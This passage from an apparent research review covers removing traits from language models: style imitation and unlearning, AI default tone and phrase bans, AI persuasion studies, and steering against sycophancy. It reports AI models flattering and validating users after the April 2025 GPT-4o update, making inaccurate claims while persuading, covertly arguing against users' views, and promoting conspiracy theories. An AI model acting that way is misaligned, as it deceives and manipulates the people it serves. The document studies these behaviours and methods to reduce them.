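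Models may do better with famous authors, whose books they have probably seen in training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and graduates of US creative writing programmes imitate 50 prize-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

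| Readers | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| College-educated general readers | 51% | 80% |

The general readers rarely agreed with one another about the prompted passages, so their 51% may be mostly guesswork. The trained writers agreed much more, and fine-tuning reversed their preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal among expert readers and calls the fine-tuning a form of "style extraction".

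Testing with prompts can therefore greatly underestimate how well a model could imitate an author after a little more training. A removal test that uses only prompts might pass a model that never imitated the author well when prompted, even before the removal. Restoring a voice is also cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words had a median cost of $81, and the amount the author had written made little difference to the results. As with painters, though, a voice that returns after training on the author's books may be newly learned.

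### Style in European copyright law

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, argue that European Union copyright law comes closer than US law to protecting style. EU law protects a work as its "author's own intellectual creation", meaning that it must reflect the author's free and creative choices. On their reading, these choices can include the narrative voice, the characters, the order of events and the style, so a text could infringe copyright without repeating a sentence of the original.

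This does not give authors a monopoly on a way of writing. EU copyright law protects expression, not ideas, and has an exception for pastiche. Scharrenberg and Sun, drawing on a 2025 opinion by an adviser to the EU's highest court, describe pastiche as a recognisable, skilful imitation of a style that pays tribute to its source. An open homage could therefore be lawful partly because it imitates the style well.

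In GEMA v. OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights count as a reproduction, even if the weights encode them only as probabilities. By that reasoning, a developer who only suppressed the lyrics in the model's output would still have a copy of them. But the case was about particular lyrics, and it doesn't follow that a lyricist's style in the weights would also count as a copy.

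### Unlearning Dutch authors

Scharrenberg and Sun turned their reading of the law into a set of automatic tests called PSALM. The language model GPT-5-nano compares two texts and scores their similarity as 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Two tests cover style (writing style and narrative voice), and four cover content (characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world). The writing-style score depends mostly on vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm and organisation, and tone contributes about 5%. Four more tests estimate whether an exception such as parody might apply, or whether the similarity comes only from stock material.

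The researchers applied PSALM to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, using about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900. Other language models translated the passages into English and modern Dutch and wrote a request for each passage, such as one for a scene "in the style of" the author. For each language, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama on all the pairs of requests and passages, then tried to make it forget roughly 130 pairs. These included all the passages by some authors and those from single books by others.

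The unlearning method was Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO). For a request x and a passage y that the model should forget, the standard form of its loss is

loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β), with r = p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)

Here p_old is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave the passage before unlearning, p_new is its current probability, and β is a setting. Training reduces the loss by making the passage less probable. Gradient ascent also does this, but NPO multiplies each step by

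2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 once the passage is a tenth as probable as before, so the changes get smaller as the passage becomes less probable. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions for the passages it should keep.

The table gives average similarity to the passages the model was supposed to forget. Word overlap combines exact matches with two measures of shared word sequences. The study reports the results after unlearning as ranges that cover both languages, and gives one range for style and content combined.

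| Measure | Original model (English / Dutch) | After fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Style | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Content | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

The unlearned models no longer produced exact matches. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning reduces literal copying more than it reduces similarity in style and content. The scores after unlearning support this, but the English model already had a style score of 0.18 before it saw any of the passages, so part of the remaining score does not come from them. Fine-tuning raised the English style score by 0.82, and 6% to 16% of that increase remained after unlearning, compared with 6% to 8% of the increase in word overlap. In Dutch, 17% to 26% of the style increase remained, compared with 8% to 10% for word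 overlap. The evidence that style is harder to unlearn than wording is therefore stronger in Dutch than in English.

The original model is also the wrong standard for complete removal. A retain-only model would have trained on the other 350 or so passages, including books by some of the same authors. It would probably have learned something of their styles, so it might score above 0.18 without training on any of the forgotten passages. The original model's prompts may also have been less specific. The study's main text describes them as abstract scenarios, but an appendix treats the prompts for all the models as the same. If the prompts did differ, some of the remaining similarity may come from prompts that named the characters and events.

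The results also show more about recitation than about voice. A word overlap near 1 means the fine-tuned models were repeating the passages almost exactly, and a repeated passage automatically gets a high style score. The prompts for the fine-tuned and unlearned models came from the training data, so the study doesn't show whether either could write a new scene in an author's voice. NPO makes particular passages less probable, but its loss has no term for what those passages have in common.

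A stronger test would have the unlearned model and a retain-only model each write new scenes. Researchers could then use predictive comparison, which doesn't rely on another model to judge the scenes. They would train a small model on the author's other books and check whether it predicted the unlearned model's scenes any better than the retain-only model's.

Unlearning also affected the works that the models were supposed to keep. The writing-style score for passages from these works fell from 0.99 to 0.82 in English and from 0.95 to 0.83 in Dutch, although the Dutch change was not statistically significant. Exact matches fell by about half in both languages, though a publisher might consider less recitation of the kept books an improvement.

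PSALM itself needs more checking. Scharrenberg and Sun validated it on 50 pairs of texts that they had designed to represent particular levels of similarity, and the average error was only 0.037. This shows that GPT-5-nano applies their criteria consistently, but not that readers or judges would agree with its scores. The machine translations may also have added some of the translating model's style to all eleven authors' texts. Despite the averages, some outputs for forgotten passages were still very similar or nearly identical to the originals on individual tests.

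### The model's own default tone

People often complain that AI writing all sounds the same, and there is good evidence that models pull other people's writing towards a common style. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured 13 features of style in 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken recollections, before and after GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote them. When asked to improve the stories while preserving their meaning, all three models changed each of the 13 features in the same direction. The table shows some of the average changes.

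| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Function words | −8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds more composed. The models also used more abstract nouns, more phrases that look back on events, and fewer words such as "because" that spell out the narrator's reasoning.

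A plain request to rewrite the story had about the same effect as a request to improve it, so the word "improve" was not the cause. A request to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. This worked better on what the models tended to add, such as emotional words, than on what they tended to remove, such as function words and first-person pronouns. It could also backfire. In a plain account of messaging an unhappy stranger online, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and other literary touches, despite the instruction.

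Rewriting removed most of what made each writer identifiable. When van Nuenen used Burrows' Delta to match each rewritten story to its original, the method succeeded for 15.7% of GPT-5.4's versions, 2.3% of Claude's and 0.3% of Gemini's, which is no better than chance. The rewrites preserved meaning fairly well by an automatic measure. A company could suppress a protected author's voice by having a second model rewrite any output that imitates it, but this would leave the first model's weights unchanged.

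The study had no comparison group of human editors, who might also have expanded contractions and varied repeated words. It can't show which stage of training produces the shared style, or whether readers notice all of these changes.

A model's default tone persists even when it imitates another writer. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to identify whether a text was a real review or an imitation by one of the six models, and which model wrote it. It was right for about 87% of texts. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro were the hardest pair to separate, so the classifier would probably identify the developer even more accurately. However, several of the words most useful to the classifier, including "don't" and "I've", appear twice in its list of features. This is probably because some sources use straight apostrophes and others curly ones. If so, the classifier partly relies on typography.

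### Banning overused phrases

The most recognisable parts of a model's default tone are its stock phrases. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each of several models with human text. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often as in human writing, and the words "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" appeared together about 1,200 times as often. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" about six times as often as people do.

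The simplest way to remove a voice is to forbid certain tokens, but this also blocks words that weren't targeted. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", forbidding the first token blocks every other word that starts with it. Banning 8,000 patterns this way lowered Gemma's score for writing quality from 68 out of 100 to 28.

Their alternative, the Antislop Sampler, waits until the whole phrase has appeared. The program then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and chooses again:

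p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

Here s sets the strength of the ban from 0 to 1. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2 and the user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. If the word's probability was 0.99, the ban lowers it to 0.0099. But the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, too low to pass the sampler's threshold, so the model still writes "tapestry". At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern without lowering the writing score. It also made generation 69% to 96% slower, depending on the length of the list.

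Paech and colleagues therefore developed a training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), that builds the ban into the weights. Each example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the accepted ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". If y_r is the model's score for the rejected token and y_c its score for an accepted one, the main part of the loss is

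log(1 + e^(m − (y_c − y_r)))

This term falls as the accepted token's score rises relative to the rejected token's, and the method switches it off once the accepted token's score is higher by m. Other terms keep the scores of the remaining vocabulary close to their original values.

The table compares FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. Other language models graded the writing.

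| Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO did much less damage than DPO and removed at least as many of the patterns. It was less successful on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which this kind of training damaged more easily. The researchers limited the changes to that model's output layer, and FTPO removed only 66% of the patterns.

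By design, these methods suppress phrases without removing the model's ability to produce them. At moderate strength, the sampler blocked about 90% of listed phrases in ordinary writing but allowed them when a user explicitly asked for them. With Gemma, FTPO changed only the last five layers and the output layer, so everything the earlier layers had learned stayed in place.

### What is left without the phrases

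*Antislop* doesn't show whether readers or detection software would find the resulting text less typical of AI, because Paech and colleagues left that to future work. Any change is likely to be modest. FTPO's replacements are other tokens to which the same model already assigned high probability, so training may just replace one overused name with another. The model's vocabulary was about as varied after training as before, or slightly less so, which is more consistent with substitution than with a broader style.

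The features in van Nuenen's study are even harder to remove with a ban list. Some of the largest changes were in function words and the spread of vocabulary, and a ban list can't include words such as "the". A developer could ban dashes, but the model would still have to connect its clauses, and its choice of commas or full stops would also be part of its style. A long text can still be easy to identify after every conspicuous phrase has been removed, as in the example of two authors whose habits differ by 1% per token.

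In the study of prize-winning authors, trained writers tended to reject the prompted passages that detection software most strongly classified as AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that measurable features of style, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of this tendency, leaving most of it unexplained. A better list of clichés might raise that figure, but it would have to be much higher for banning clichés to solve most of the problem.

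Fine-tuning on a single author changed much more. The detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, and it never misclassified the human passages. Pangram rarely detected the default tone after fine-tuning, but only because another writer's voice had replaced it. The test covered only passages in the chosen author's style, so the default tone might still return when the same model writes an email.

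## Could a persuasion technique be removed while the model stays informative?

A developer could probably remove a particular technique, such as false urgency, without making a model much less informative, but no one appears to have published an experiment that does this by changing a model's weights. Removing persuasiveness as a whole would reduce informativeness much more. In the largest experiments, language models changed people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of relevant claims, so a model that could no longer persuade anyone would probably also be worse at explaining things.

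### Techniques and effects

Readers can recognise some persuasion techniques from the text alone, such as a claim that only two places are left, just as they can recognise a writer's voice. Persuasiveness, however, is an effect on readers, so it can vary from one reader to another. The same paragraph about vaccine safety might change a worried parent's mind but have no effect on a nurse who already agrees with it. Researchers therefore measure persuasiveness by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model.

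The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most developers would want to remove only manipulation, but it often can't be identified from the wording alone. "The offer ends tonight" is useful information if it's true and false urgency if the shop is lying. A doctor's warning that smoking causes lung cancer is both frightening and true. A model trained to avoid all urgent or frightening language would also leave out real deadlines and true warnings. Removing only false urgency requires a model that can distinguish real deadlines from invented ones.

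### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

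The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two established techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point.

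Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models to be more persuasive. Fine-tuning two Llama models on about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. Persuasiveness rose by 2.3 points when they trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This method doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies, so someone could use it to recover some persuasiveness after a developer had reduced it, provided the edited model still sometimes wrote a persuasive reply.

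Developers' ordinary training also affects how persuasive a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and the more persuasive one made fewer accurate claims. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven they tested and Grok the least.

Across all conditions in the 2025 experiments, the number of fact-checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The figure was 75% among models that had their developers' own training, with or without further training. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These correlations fit the results of the randomised instructions, though a prompt that asks for facts may also change a reply's tone or structure.

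Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o it was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. A large Llama model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive. This only weakly supports that explanation, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

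### Limiting how much the model can say

A later experiment shows what a model would lose if its persuasiveness were reduced crudely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They also averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54.

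The researchers then made the models write replies of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending them. With these limits, the models only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. Fact-checkable claims fell by two thirds, from about 37 per conversation to 12, while persuasion fell by about 30%, or 4.2 points. People's ratings of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well understood they felt fell by 7. The limits therefore removed a larger share of the information than of the persuasion.

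Persuading still differs from informing, since false claims can persuade people too. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the partner had lied. A developer could in principle remove the false claims without losing anything worth keeping.

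Information may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research suggests that dense information is less effective at prompting political action than at changing attitudes. Limiting the number of claims a model makes might therefore leave it fairly good at getting people to sign a petition.

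### Removing one ingredient at a time

The closest thing to a removal test changed the model's instructions but not its weights. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. The table shows the average fall in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
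|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told the model would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The instruction to inform made the model much less likely to build rapport and look for common ground, but it hardly changed the use of evidence, and persuasion didn't fall noticeably. Across the conversations, storytelling and appeals to empathy weren't linked to larger changes in belief. A developer could probably remove these techniques with little loss, but the model would remain about as persuasive. The researchers didn't test false urgency or threats, which might have stronger effects.

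The experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences. It could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things, including specific facts, sources and precise wording, and Costello and colleagues say that it doesn't cleanly isolate facts.

The answer may be different for political questions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models clearly shifted people's positions when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. One likely reason for the difference is that nearly all the evidence about whether the moon landing was faked supports the same conclusion, so informing people about it is much the same as arguing that it was real. But facts about tax policy can support either side, and a persuasive case depends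 partly on which facts the model leaves out.

For contested questions, it might be better to remove the model's tendency to select evidence for only one side. A model that presented the best evidence for both sides would be more informative and probably less persuasive. But one-sidedness is spread across the whole answer, since every sentence in a misleading answer can be true.

### Banning false claims

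*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model can mislead people with true statements. In conversations with participants, GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In one experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Instruction | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
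|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Persuade using only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The ban on false claims reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, without clearly weakening its ability to debunk them. The ban probably had a larger effect here than in the political experiments because about 91% of the theories were false, and few true claims support a false theory.

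Part of the reduction came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it kept 64% of its usual effect, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. An instruction can therefore separate outright lying from informing fairly well, but it leaves much of the misleading selection of facts in place.

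GPT-5.2 behaved this way without being told to. When it was asked to promote a theory and explicitly allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted the theory as instructed. GPT-5.2's developer had evidently made the model avoid arguing for falsehoods while keeping it persuasive about the truth. The ability to argue for falsehoods may only be suppressed, since the experiment didn't test whether a little fine-tuning would restore it.

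### Why ordinary use is a poor test

A persuasive model can have almost no effect on people's views in everyday conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

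The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The 1-point result depends on both how often the policy came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did, so it doesn't show that covert arguments are weak in themselves.

Given the gap between 1 and 21 points, a developer who tested removal by measuring persuasion only in ordinary use might conclude that a model had lost an ability it still had. Image researchers face a similar problem when an erased style is absent from ordinary outputs but reappears when they search for inputs that produce it.

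### Finding techniques inside the model

Removing a technique from the weights would be easier if researchers could first find it there. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear classifiers, called linear probes, on a model's activations. As a small Llama model processed a conversation, one probe estimated whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. They trained this probe on only about 100 synthetic examples of each appeal.

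The researchers tested the probe on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. At most points, its estimates were closer to those of GPT-4.1-Nano, an OpenAI model that served as the reference, than the answers Llama gave when asked directly. But this is agreement with another model and may not be accuracy. When GPT-4 and a person labelled the strategies, their agreement was only κ = 0.33, where

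κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If labellers disagree this much about what counts as an emotional appeal, a developer will struggle to say what an edit should remove. The categories are also broad, since an emotional appeal could be a threat or an expression of sympathy.

A second probe estimated whether the persuasion was succeeding. In one conversation, its estimate correctly fell when the person refused to donate, but wrongly rose again when the two said a friendly goodbye. The probe had partly learned to detect friendliness, so an edit based on it might make the model less polite.

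Jaipersaud and colleagues also ran the probes on conversations that other people and models had written. The activations that help Llama recognise an emotional appeal may not be the ones it uses to write one, and the researchers didn't test the effect of removing them.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) changed a model to see whether it would start persuading people without being asked. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the replies of an "evil" character, the share of cases in which it argued for harmless factual claims fell from 91% to 6%. They suggest that it was arguing for falsehoods instead. Training can clearly change what a model argues for, but here it changed the model's character broadly and made it less likely to defend true claims.

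### What a removal experiment would need

A direct test could start with pairs of replies that contain the same facts, one with a technique such as false urgency and one without. The developer would train the model to prefer the plain version, then give people replies from the original and edited models. A short quiz would show whether they had learned as much. The effect of the technique itself would be

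change in belief after the original reply − change in belief after the same facts in plain prose

The plain version is a fair baseline, much as a retain-only model is for image erasure, because the edit shouldn't make the model less persuasive than the facts alone. Based on the figures in *Just the Facts*, a rough estimate for GPT-4's persuasive manner is 10.9 − 11.6 = −0.7, or no detectable effect, although the facts in the two versions weren't identical.

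The developer would also need to check whether the technique returned when a user described it without naming it, or after further training on unrelated text. False urgency would be a sensible technique to try first, because the plain version of a reply is easy to write. Deleting the invented deadline leaves every true statement in place.

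## Can flattery or another disposition be subtracted from a trained language model?

Developers can make a language model flatter its users less by subtracting a direction from its activations while it runs, a method called steering. In small open models, this suppresses flattery well and usually leaves the text coherent. But steering often changes other behaviour too, and the weights still contain whatever produced the flattery. Flattery is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Researchers usually study flattery as part of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users too much, often at the expense of the truth.

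### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a training stage that scores the model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had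 focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the user trial and released the update. Such a trial is a poor way to detect flattery because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had probably encouraged the flattery in training.

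On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

The new system prompt only suppressed the trait. The rollback replaced the model with one that had never received the update, which, for the update's effects, is as good as a retain-only model. But it left in place whatever sycophancy the previous version had, and it presumably discarded the update's better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and after the rollback it still planned to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A developer can also only roll back a trait that appeared recently enough for an acceptable older version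 to exist.

### Finding a direction and using it

Subtracting a trait from the model itself starts with two sets of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The developer records the model's activations at a chosen layer and takes the difference between the averages:

w = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

There are two common ways to use w. The developer can subtract a fixed amount of it from every activation h while the model generates text:

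h′ = h − αw

Or the developer can project the direction out, which removes however much of it each activation contains:

h′ = h − (h · u)u, where u = w / ‖w‖

Projection gives the two sets the same average, which is the condition that LEACE also meets. But ordinary replies may normally have a little of the direction in them, and projection removes that as well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a gentler method called activation capping, which acts only when an activation leaves its normal range. For an unwanted trait with an upper limit τ, the formula is

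h′ = h − max(h · u − τ, 0)u

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers, one for agreement and one for warmth. Flattering replies average (3, 5) and plain replies average (0, 1), so the difference w is (3, 4) and the unit vector u in that direction is (0.6, 0.8). The cap is 0.8, the plain replies' average value along u.

| Reply | Before | Subtract w | Project out | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
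| Flattering | (3, 5) | (0, 1) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (0, 1) |
| Plain | (0, 1) | (−3, −3) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (0, 1) |
| Warm but honest | (0, 5) | (−3, 1) | (−2.4, 1.8) | (−1.92, 2.44) |

All three methods correct the flattering reply. Subtraction also pushes the plain reply to (−3, −3), which might make it cold and contrary, while the cap leaves it unchanged. But every method removes at least half of the honest reply's warmth. The flattering examples were warmer than the plain ones, so the direction contains warmth as well as agreement.

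Lu and colleagues used capping to keep models close to their usual assistant character. They recorded three open models playing 275 roles and found the direction that separates the default assistant from the average role. Models drifted along this direction, away from the assistant, in conversations with users who were distressed or who pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they were developing a theory of AI sentience and said their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen 3 32B called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour.

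Capping also cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a bad character, without lowering scores for instruction following, knowledge, maths or emotional intelligence. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap based on these same measures, so new tests might show some loss of capability.

These methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without applying them. The same is true of CAPE, which suppresses painting styles during generation.

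### Persona vectors and steering during training

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for trait directions. Their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It generates contrasting responses, filters them and takes the difference between the averages. The traits included sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). A developer can use the vector to suppress a trait or to check whether fine-tuning has strengthened it.

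They also proposed preventative steering, in which a developer adds the flattery vector, rather than subtracting it, while fine-tuning a model on data that might teach it to flatter. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights towards it less. The developer then removes the vector, and the model should flatter less than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting is similar but supplies the trait through an instruction. Preventative steering limits what a model learns from new data, so it isn't a way to remove a trait the model already has.

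Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested both uses on three open models. The original models' sycophancy and hallucination scores ranged from 4% to 34%, and fell below 6% when the researchers subtracted the vector during generation. The text stayed coherent except when they steered Llama against hallucination, where the coherence score dropped to 40% at the highest strength.

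To test preventative steering, they fine-tuned the models on data chosen to teach each trait. Without steering, trait scores rose to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores at the highest steering strength, and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded without and with steering.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests, sycophancy training | Harmful requests, hallucination training |
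|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 77% | 20% → 14% | 72% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% | 8% → 12% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76% | 70% | 48% → 48% | 91% → 6% |

Preventative steering therefore blocked only part of either trait. Steering against hallucination also greatly changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Most of that change came at low steering strengths, where the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this side effect, because scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

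In this case the side effect was welcome. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering may largely have counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and inconsistent effects. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests in another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

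### Is sycophancy one trait?

Subtracting "sycophancy" makes most sense if the model represents it as one thing. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours:

- Sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a false claim by the user, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally.
- Genuine agreement, where the model repeats a claim that is true.
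- Sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false agreement (with a user who is wrong) and true agreement (with a user who is right) were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (0.07), although they moved somewhat closer again in later layers. Praise had its own direction throughout. So the model represents false and true agreement differently, even though the two can look alike in the text. A developer who subtracted the direction for false agreement in an early layer would probably also make the model less likely to agree with users who are right.

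Steering along each direction mainly changed the intended behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1.0 point. The separation was less clean for praise in Llama 3.1 8B, where the corresponding changes were 38.8 and 7.9 points. The unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims in this test, so the researchers could only increase sycophantic agreement. These results are therefore weaker evidence that a developer can reduce it as selectively.

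Sycophantic agreement may itself have distinct parts. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated giving in on a fact from giving in on an opinion. In each test conversation, the user pushed back after the model had corrected them or stayed neutral. The internal directions for the two behaviors were similar in Gemma 3 12B (cosine 0.84) but not in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.11), so how sycophancy divides depends on the model.

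In Llama, steering with a single combined vector reduced sycophancy to, at best, 11% on facts and 14% on opinions. Using the two vectors separately reduced it to 9% and 7%. Some of this gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one, which gives more settings to try.

Steering a model with vectors nearly perpendicular to its sycophancy vector can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used such vectors, ready-made for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, and measured how strongly a model preferred the answer that matched a user's stated philosophical opinion. On average, the role vectors reduced this preference 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B. When steered towards Skeptic or Judge, Qwen still gave the correct fact for all 16 true and false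 claims they tried.

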